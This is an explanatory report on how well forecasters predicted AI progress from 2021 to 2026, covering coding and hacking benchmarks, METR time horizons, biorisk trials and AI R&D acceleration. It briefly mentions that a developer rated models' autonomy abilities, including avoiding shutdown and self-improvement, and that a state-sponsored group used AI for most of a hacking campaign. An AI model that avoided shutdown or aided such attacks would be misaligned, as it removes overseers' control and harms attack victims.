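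The RAND Forecasting Initiative also excluded attacks by criminals and espionage that did not disrupt services. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80% to 90% of a hacking campaign, but this did not count because its purpose was espionage. Mythos Preview appeared less than three months before the question closed, and Anthropic at first restricted it to vetted defenders, so the outcome is a poor guide to what attackers would do with such models.

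## Forecasts of coding skill and autonomy, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 forecasters also predicted how well AI models would write software and how long a task the models could finish without help. Some forecasts predicted too little progress and others too much. Experts on one panel thought the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would not reach 33% until 2030, but a model reached it soon after they answered. *AI 2027*, whose hacking forecast for 2025 was close to the result, predicted faster progress in coding that year than models made.

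### Why researchers watch coding and task length

Much of AI research is programming, so a model that programs well enough could do much of the work of building its successor. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate. Developers would then have much less time to prepare safeguards for the models that followed.

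Researchers also worry about models acting without supervision. If a model loses track of its task after ten minutes, a person has to keep checking its work and will probably notice when it does something it shouldn't. People have fewer chances to notice this with a model that can work alone for a day. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length is a useful measure of how well models work alone because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing together many actions than with the skills any single step requires.

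METR calculates an 80% time horizon for software tasks, as AISI does for hacking, and both measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR records how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the results, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. It also publishes a 50% horizon, which is much longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 80% horizon was 25 minutes and the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

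A model with a three-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every three-hour job unsupervised. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other people or agents, and few have severe penalties for mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences. The horizon is therefore better evidence about automating well-defined programming than about automating research, where choosing the problem is part of the job.

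### The panel and an early reporting error

The forecasts for hard programming problems come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run through 2028. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month the institute sends participants new questions and asks them to explain their answers in writing. The "median expert" on LEAP may be an economist or a policy analyst, but this probably matters less than it seems, because the institute found few differences between the four professions in the first three surveys.

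The institute misreported one early result. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and its first report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Someone almost certain that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario would also be almost certain that it would lose, since the winner among three options must get at least a third of the votes. The rapid scenario could also win the vote even if the abilities it describes had not arrived, because it would only have to be the closest of the three. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

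### Hard programming problems

The error did not affect LEAP's forecasts of test scores. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The test's makers keep adding new problems, and models may do worse on those, but the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33%.

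That quarter's set has only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader who commented on the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, and three different problems between them. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that AI could solve from three to five, a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

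The objection is good if the score is meant to measure ability. With five successes in 15 attempts, the 95% interval for a model's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still get five or more right about 5% of the time.

Luck on a small test is a poor defence of the forecast, though, because the institute asked for the highest score of any model, and a lucky high score is more likely when many models take the test. If ten models each had a 14% success rate and their luck was independent, at least one would score 33% or more about 39% of the time. Experts should have predicted a higher number to account for this. A score of 14% on 15 problems is about two correct answers, only one more than the best models already had.

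A quarter of the superforecasters expected faster progress than the median, predicting at least 60% by 2030, and their forecasts may turn out to be much more accurate.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked LEAP's members to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

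The public's median therefore proved too low within three weeks, unless METR revises its figure. The experts' median may still prove correct, but only if the horizon grows by less than 10% in almost eight months. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's tests, it would have reached about 6 hours by then.

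The same survey asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' answer is hard to square with their forecast for 2026. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it has to grow by a factor of

8 / 3.4 ≈ 2.4

to reach eight hours, which is about 1.2 doublings. Even if that happened on the first day of 2030, each doubling would have taken about 29 months, four times as long as the experts' own forecast for 2026 implies. The medians may come from different people, so this does not prove that any one expert was inconsistent. It does suggest that many of them expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or that they answered the two questions without comparing them.

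The best 80% horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes to over three hours in about nine months, nearly three doublings, although there was a statistical reason to expect some slowing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do the shortest of them can soon do the rest, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that growth should slow beyond 30 minutes, but almost all of the rise since GPT-5 was beyond that point. METR changed its set of tasks during those nine months, so the comparison is rough.

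Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025 and now works at METR, made a similar mistake about the 50% horizon. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, that is more than half of the growth she had expected for the year.

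She also warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and without harder ones METR could not tell how much more the model could do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. The 80% horizon is probably less affected by the lack of hard tasks because it falls at a shorter task length, where METR has more tasks and has timed more people doing them.

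METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The new tasks may make LEAP's forecasts harder to score, because a model can have different time horizons on the old and new sets.

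METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are directly relevant to the automation of AI research, but none of LEAP's coding forecasts covers tasks like these.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted AI's results on most coding tests more accurately than LEAP's experts did, but their predictions for Cybench were poor. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, such as in human extinction.

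The survey covered five tests that AI Digest chose for their connection to AI research. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in published software, and OSWorld uses simple office tasks on a computer.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
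| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts look better than they were. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI found that the median forecast for that benchmark was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because these errors cancelled. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it thought the result was 66.3%, but later revised the result to 72.6%, which doubled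 the error.

Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Several reasoned that developers work hard to improve on this test and that scores tend to rise quickly from the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with both points and finds it slightly puzzling that the score did not end up closer to 90%. In its own runs, all models together had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the median respondent expected a single model to solve about as many as all of them combined.

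Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third did. On average across the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained the result. That is close to the intended 80%, but five results are only weak evidence of calibration. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

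In the survey's other questions on danger, respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models. Besides the 60% chance for cyber security, the median respondent gave a 65% chance that the autonomy rating, which covered abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, would rise from Low to Medium. The median chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from Medium to High was 30%. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these forecasts, in the same order, are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, so answering 50% every time would have done about as well. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

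Epoch AI attributes the forecasting error on biological and related threats mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help people without expert training. The wet-lab trial casts some doubt on this explanation, because models from mid-2025 did not help beginners complete its main tasks. The question was resolved by OpenAI's rating, and a cautious company can raise a rating before anyone has shown that novices succeed. Respondents may therefore have misjudged OpenAI's decision more than they misjudged what a novice could do.

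### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded their scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each comparison as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which is a pace of about 0.2.

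They averaged the paces within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories. This gave an overall figure of between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarise as roughly 65%. A simple average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew about as fast as predicted. They prefer the lower figure because they consider computing power a less direct sign of how capable AI has become. That is reasonable, but a reader who weighted the categories differently could fairly arrive at 75%.

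The grade for the 80% time horizon depends even more on which forecast is used, because the scenario's graph of future horizons contained an error when it was published. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the model that the graph was supposed to show. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, but 0.66 is a better grade for the public forecast because readers saw the graph. The graph showed a horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and the longest actual horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

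Progress looked slowest in how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because the starting estimate was revised. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, and the scenario's authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original figure for the start of the year, so there was almost no progress relative to the original forecast.

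By late 2026 this part of the scenario looked much more accurate. It had predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data and found, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that this means progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

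However, the two numbers measure different things. The scenario's figure compares research with AI to research without it, while METR compared recent progress with a period in which researchers already used AI. METR's estimate also covers only one company and is based on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate is a good reason to stop citing 65% as the current pace, but it does not show that the scenario is now ahead.

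### Why a scenario's pace is not a median

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The rest is one specific path among many. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its authors should therefore expect some errors, and the number of errors is weak evidence of how well calibrated they were.

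A pace of 65% does not show whether the scenario was biased, because the scenario does not state how likely its authors thought a slower year was. A long run of results on one side of a panel's medians, by contrast, would show a bias.

Comparing the pace of progress with a forecast also requires predictions for intermediate dates, and a panel usually predicts only an end point. LEAP's experts predicted a time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 but gave no figure for May. If they expected steady growth towards 3.4 hours, progress in the survey's first 18 days was more than twelve times as fast as they predicted. Most of that ratio is due to the date on which METR happened to publish one result.

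*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people during 2027. The scenario's grade can be used to adjust these dates. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The central path from the *AI 2027* model has the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which is 35 times the LEAP experts' median forecast. To reach 120 hours from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks from May onwards. That path is very likely too high, although the LEAP median was probably too low.

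Records of real work suggest that even METR's measured horizons overstate what models can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that the 80% horizon for real research is much shorter than METR's and grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Success rates still rose quickly, though they varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

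## Who was more accurate, and why the forecasts missed

Forecasters made errors in both directions between 2021 and 2026, and some of the questions they answered are still open.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome | Error | Formally resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 50.3% | Too low | Yes |
| About 73% on MATH by June 2023 | Steinhardt | 69.6% | Slightly too high | Yes |
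| Scores on three AI tests in 2024 | XPT superforecasters and experts | Higher than most expected | Too low | Yes |
| Model matches a top virology team after 2030 | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | April 2025 | Too late | By a later test |
| 27% of novices with AI complete the laboratory tasks | 77 superforecasters and experts | 5.2% | Too high | Yes |
| 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 82% | Too low | Yes |
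| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 80.9% | Too high | Yes |
| Pace of AI progress in 2025 | *AI 2027* | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast | Graded by its authors |
| Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029 or 2031 | Superforecasters; experts | No study yet | Unknown | No |
| 33% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 33% soon after the survey | Very probably too low | No |
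| 3.4-hour time horizon at end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low | No |

Most of the forecasts that were too low or too late were about what a model can do by itself on a test, while the largest overestimate was about what beginners can do with a model's help.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

On the three XPT questions about test scores, experts gave results as high as the actual ones more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. Superforecasters came closer on the laboratory trial. Both results could be explained by a tendency among superforecasters to expect small changes, which would make them more accurate whenever the change was small. They gave lower numbers than the experts in both studies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they also expected less progress in climate technology,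 and there the lower numbers were more accurate. The results could also mean that experts are better at predicting tests and superforecasters are better at predicting people.

The trial offers some evidence of skill beyond the group medians. Of the 15 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute ranked as most accurate on 12 results of the trial, ten were superforecasters and none were virologists. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of ten or more superforecasters reaching the top 15 would have been about 1.6%, and the chance of no virologists reaching it about 1.5%. However, the institute calls its cut-off of 15 people arbitrary, and all 12 results come from the same beginners in the same laboratory, so a forecaster who simply expected beginners to struggle would probably have done well on most of them. The institute concludes that forecasting skill may have helped more than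 subject knowledge, but that one noisy result can't settle the matter.

The superforecasters' date for exploits was two years earlier than the experts'. LEAP's superforecasters also gave earlier medians than its experts for when models will complete eight-hour tasks and when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the ForecastBench medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. On these three questions, at least, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. They may have learned from their errors in the XPT, or the comparison may have changed because LEAP's experts include economists and policy analysts. None of the three questions has resolved, so it is not yet known whether the earlier dates are more accurate.

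Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved XPT questions, so the results don't support a general ranking of the two groups. The results on AI questions, however, are evidence against the common view that even subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, repeats that view.

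Both groups were small, and there were also too few questions to establish which was more accurate. A survey of a thousand superforecasters would have measured their median for the laboratory trial very precisely, but there would still have been only one trial. If one group really were closer to the truth on 60% of questions, researchers would need roughly 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck at the usual 5% threshold. The XPT has 38 resolved questions on several subjects, and its AI questions are not independent.

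More surveys of the same kind may not help either. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI produced certain results in AI research. Nobody can score those answers directly unless the results occur.

### Knowledge of current models

Some forecasters underestimated future scores because they didn't know how good models already were. The best evidence for this comes from AI Digest's survey, and it is closer to an experiment than the evidence for any other explanation. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3. The median FrontierMath forecast was too low among people who answered before the announcement and slightly too high among those who answered afterwards. The two groups were different people, but they answered the same question within a few weeks of each other, so the news about o3 probably explains most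 of the difference.

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU in 2023 looks like the same mistake, since it was below the score that two existing models could already reach in combination.

Forecasters sometimes lacked information because nobody had published it. Participants in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, could not look up a model's score on the VCT. They could have learned from reading more about AI that models were improving quickly, but not that some already outscored the typical virologist on this test.

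Poor knowledge of models explains the missed forecasts for the laboratory trial much less well. SecureBio had published o3's VCT score in April 2025, and Active Site first contacted the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August. A forecaster who knew that o3 outscored 94% of virologists would have had more reason to expect a large benefit for beginners, so knowing more about models may have made the forecast worse.

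### Past rates of change

Forecasters may also miss accelerations because they assume AI will keep improving at its past rate. AISI's estimate of progress in hacking is consistent with this, since new models exceeded it within months, although AISI was measuring a trend rather than making a prediction.

Forecasters often expected progress to slow. Epoch AI found that some respondents to AI Digest's survey called Cybench hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. LEAP's experts predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with their own forecast for 2026 unless they expected progress to slow sharply. These forecasters would have been more accurate if they had relied more on recent rates of change.

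How much closer extrapolating past results would have come depends on the method. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to past results shortly after the survey closed and predicted 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The survey's median was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. If the paper's curve fairly represents the trend at the time, the respondents' failure to extend that trend explains only about four points of their 20-point error. Dean's extrapolation gave 80%, under somewhat different rules.

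Forecasters also have to decide which past trend to extend. After Minerva, extending the recent rise in MATH scores would have overshot the 2023 result by more than 15 points. Steinhardt expected progress to slow, as it had on other tests, and his second MATH forecast, about 73%, was only about three points too high. Following the trend would have improved the Cybench forecast, however.

### Subject knowledge without knowledge of AI

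Specialists may know a great deal about virus experiments but very little about language models. The virologists whom SecureBio questioned after the VCT did not use language models in their work, which is some direct evidence for this. If this ignorance caused the forecasting errors, people with only subject knowledge should do worst on questions about AI.

Virologists gave the least accurate forecasts for the laboratory trial, but much of their error concerned the participants who had only the internet. Ignorance of AI cannot explain that error, because those participants had no AI. The virologists' median forecasts of AI's effect were more cautious than the superforecasters'.

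The VCT forecasts don't help test the explanation either. Superforecasters, who were not chosen for knowledge of virology, also expected particular capabilities to take until 2030. To test the explanation, researchers would have to record how closely each respondent follows AI and check whether those who follow it more closely make more accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute breaks down the experts by expertise in biosecurity and laboratory biology, but not by knowledge of language models.

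Knowing more about AI would not necessarily make forecasters agree, let alone make them right. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Questions that fit the real task badly

Wording can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, which is a good reason to expect some delay, but 69 years is very long. They also report that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so two surveys with dates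 ten years apart may differ only in how they asked the question.

Wording does not explain the errors on MATH or Cybench, where forecasters predicted a score on a named test. It matters more when a reader treats the forecast as a statement about danger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can bring people with limited biology training up to expert level or beyond, but they studied work done on a computer. The laboratory trial used some of the same models and found no measurable benefit on its main tasks. Someone who thought of "help with biology" as a single ability would have expected too little help on the computer or too much in the laboratory.

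The forecasters for the trial seem to have misjudged how much a model's knowledge would help a beginner in the lab. The wording of the question does not explain their error, because the institute asked them directly what share of each group would complete the three tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts already disagreed about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Some think it is a serious obstacle for novices, and others think it matters much less.

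### Selection of surprising cases

Forecasts that prove badly wrong get more attention than forecasts that are still unresolved, which can make good forecasters look much worse than they are.

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance that a model will cross it within a year and a 50% chance within five years, and suppose these probabilities are exactly right. After one year, models will have crossed about ten of the milestones, each at least four years before its median date. A writer who looks only at those ten will conclude that every forecast was years too late, even though the probabilities were correct.

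The proper test uses the whole list. If p₁ is the probability that a model crosses the first milestone within the year, p₂ the probability for the next, and so on, then

expected number of crossings = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

In the example, the expected number of crossings is 100 × 0.10 = 10. If models cross 10 milestones, the forecasts were right on average, but if they cross 20, the forecasts were probably too low. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, and 20 or more crossings would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the forecasts were right.

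AI milestones are not independent, however. Suppose that one year in five is a fast year, in which every milestone has a 34% chance, and that the chance is only 4% in the other four. The average is

0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%

so 10% is still the right forecast for someone who cannot tell which kind of year is coming. Yet a fast year would bring about 34 crossings and a slow one about four. A list of 100 milestones watched for a single year may therefore contain little more information than one milestone. Researchers need results from several years.

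The median forecasts in AI Digest's survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own models' rating for cyber security, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and related threats. That amounts to 1.55 expected increases, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the decisions were independent, this would happen about 12% of the time. The same company made all three decisions, so the result is even less surprising than a 12% event.

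The same test weakens the case against the VCT forecasters. They considered thirteen scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts one capability as reached and another as likely reached within months. If the yearly chance is constant, a forecaster whose median is six years away gives each threshold about an 11% chance of being crossed in the first year, and one whose median is fifteen years away gives it about 5%. Across thirteen independent thresholds, the expected number of crossings is between 0.65 and 1.4. The chance of two or more is 43% at the higher rate and 14% at the lower one.

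These percentages make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because models crossed the thresholds within months rather than a full year. The count of two is a minimum, since some of the other capabilities can only be confirmed by a trial. For example, nobody has run a trial to test whether 10% or 50% of non-experts can synthesise influenza virus. Those two scenarios overlap, because any model that meets the 50% threshold also meets the 10% one.

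The researchers chose to measure the VCT threshold because participants had linked it to a large increase in risk, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Selection bias would be a bigger problem if they had instead searched all thirteen thresholds for one that a model had already crossed.

Forecasts for a fixed date avoid most of this selection bias, provided the organisers report every question. The Hypermind contest, the XPT's questions about test scores and AI Digest's survey all used fixed dates, so their questions resolved whether progress was fast or slow. The first round of Hypermind forecasts and the XPT forecasts were still mostly too low. Selection therefore cannot explain the whole underestimate, though these studies cover few tests and the scores tend to rise together. The laboratory forecasts are also free of this bias, since the institute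 collected them before anyone knew the result.

The worm survey cannot be used for this test because it covers only one threshold and its published dates come without probabilities. The biorisk survey could be used if researchers published the full distributions and measured all thirteen capabilities. LEAP is better suited, since it has many questions with fixed rules and will run through 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also covers many milestones, but someone would have to decide whether AI had really reached each one.

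### Extending past trends

Trend extrapolation replaces a forecaster's judgement about each case with a curve fitted to past results. Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways to do this and used a method with two steps. They began with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. Among the best models of each period, the ratings had risen almost in a straight line with release date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score on a particular test:

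rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

Here a, b, c and d are numbers chosen to fit past data, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the prediction can't exceed 100%.

To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six tests. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve drawn directly from release date to score. Replacing the ratings with a summary of each model's results on other tests reduced the error to 8.2 points, but those results were not available for every leading model. Some predictions covered only two months, so the check is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

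Their forecasts for January 2026 cover three of the tests in AI Digest's survey, which allows a direct comparison with human judgement:

| Test | Trend extrapolation, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Actual result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The extrapolation was slightly closer than the survey on two tests and much further off on the third, RE-Bench. That comparison is harsh on the extrapolation. Pimpale and colleagues had only results from METR, which had not tried hard to get the best performance from each model, so they expected their forecast to be too low. They also fitted their curves mostly to models from before OpenAI's o1, which showed that a model could improve its answers by reasoning for longer. Unlike the extrapolation, the survey forecasts could reflect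 this development.

A forecast's starting point also depends on how hard developers try to get good results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62.2% with the best publicly known set-up. They therefore forecast scores of 54% for simple set-ups and 87% for the best ones in January 2026. This 33-point difference is larger than the rise most forecasters expected from a year of progress.

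Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that the 87% forecast was "largely on point", because leading models scored around 80% in early 2026 and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. He used this to argue that the newest models' hacking abilities were not a sudden jump. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in showing that their models' abilities were foreseeable.

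His example is also a programming test. The same team's forecast for Cybench, the hacking test, was 16 points too low. Their best guess for when a model would score 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Meserole himself reports that Mythos, which Anthropic announced that April, completed every task. AISI also measured Mythos's hacking ability as well above the earlier trend. The team did better on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted a score of 90% around March 2026.

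Flaws in SWE-bench Verified make the forecast for it harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks lower scores, while earlier exposure to the answers raises them. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87%. Mythos's reported score of 93% shows that a model can pass some of them, but it doesn't show whether the model used skill or memory. The forecast was fairly close to the reported scores, but nobody can say how close it was to models' real programming ability.

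In the XPT, even the participants' combined forecasts were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends, though most of those questions were not about AI. But extrapolation requires a series of past measurements. No series of VCT scores had been published when forecasters gave their dates, and one laboratory trial with novices is not enough to establish a trend.

### Group medians and panels of language models

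Using group medians improved accuracy in the XPT by about one standard deviation, but a median cannot correct an error that most forecasters share. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' median was 16% and the median of all 77 forecasters was 27%, so including the experts moved the combined forecast further from the result.

Panels of language models are a newer alternative to panels of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, imitated the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise. They gave the same language model five different expert roles, used a model to write the summaries, and averaged the final answers. This process takes minutes, while three rounds with human experts typically take three to four months.

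They tested the panels on three sets of hacking tasks, including Cybench. In each test they hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the remaining results with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. The correlation between the estimates and the actual rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, depending on the test and the model.

A high correlation shows that the panels ranked the agents in roughly the right order, but not that their estimates were accurate. A panel whose estimates were always exactly 20 points too low would still have a correlation of 1. On Cybench, the panels also did better than a rule that predicts each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores, but this means little. The rule is bound to have a correlation of −1, because leaving out a high score lowers the average and leaving out a low score raises it.

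Memorized scores may also have helped on Cybench, which was published before the models' training data ended. The panel's estimates were poor until it was given the agents' names. Lorenz and Fritz take this as a sign that the panel reasoned from the evidence, but names would also have improved the estimates if the panel had memorized published scores. Correlations were just as high on the other two tests, which were published after the training data ended, so memorized scores cannot be the whole explanation.

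The larger limitation is that the hidden result came from the same set as the results the panel could see. Inferring a missing result is much easier than predicting what next year's models will do, so a panel could do it very well and still miss a jump like the one to Mythos.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the language-model panels' estimates of cyber risk with those of human experts. In one comparison, the models differed from a human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows the true values of those risks, so the comparison shows only that the models can reproduce a human panel's answers cheaply. If the humans share a mistake, the models may reproduce it too.

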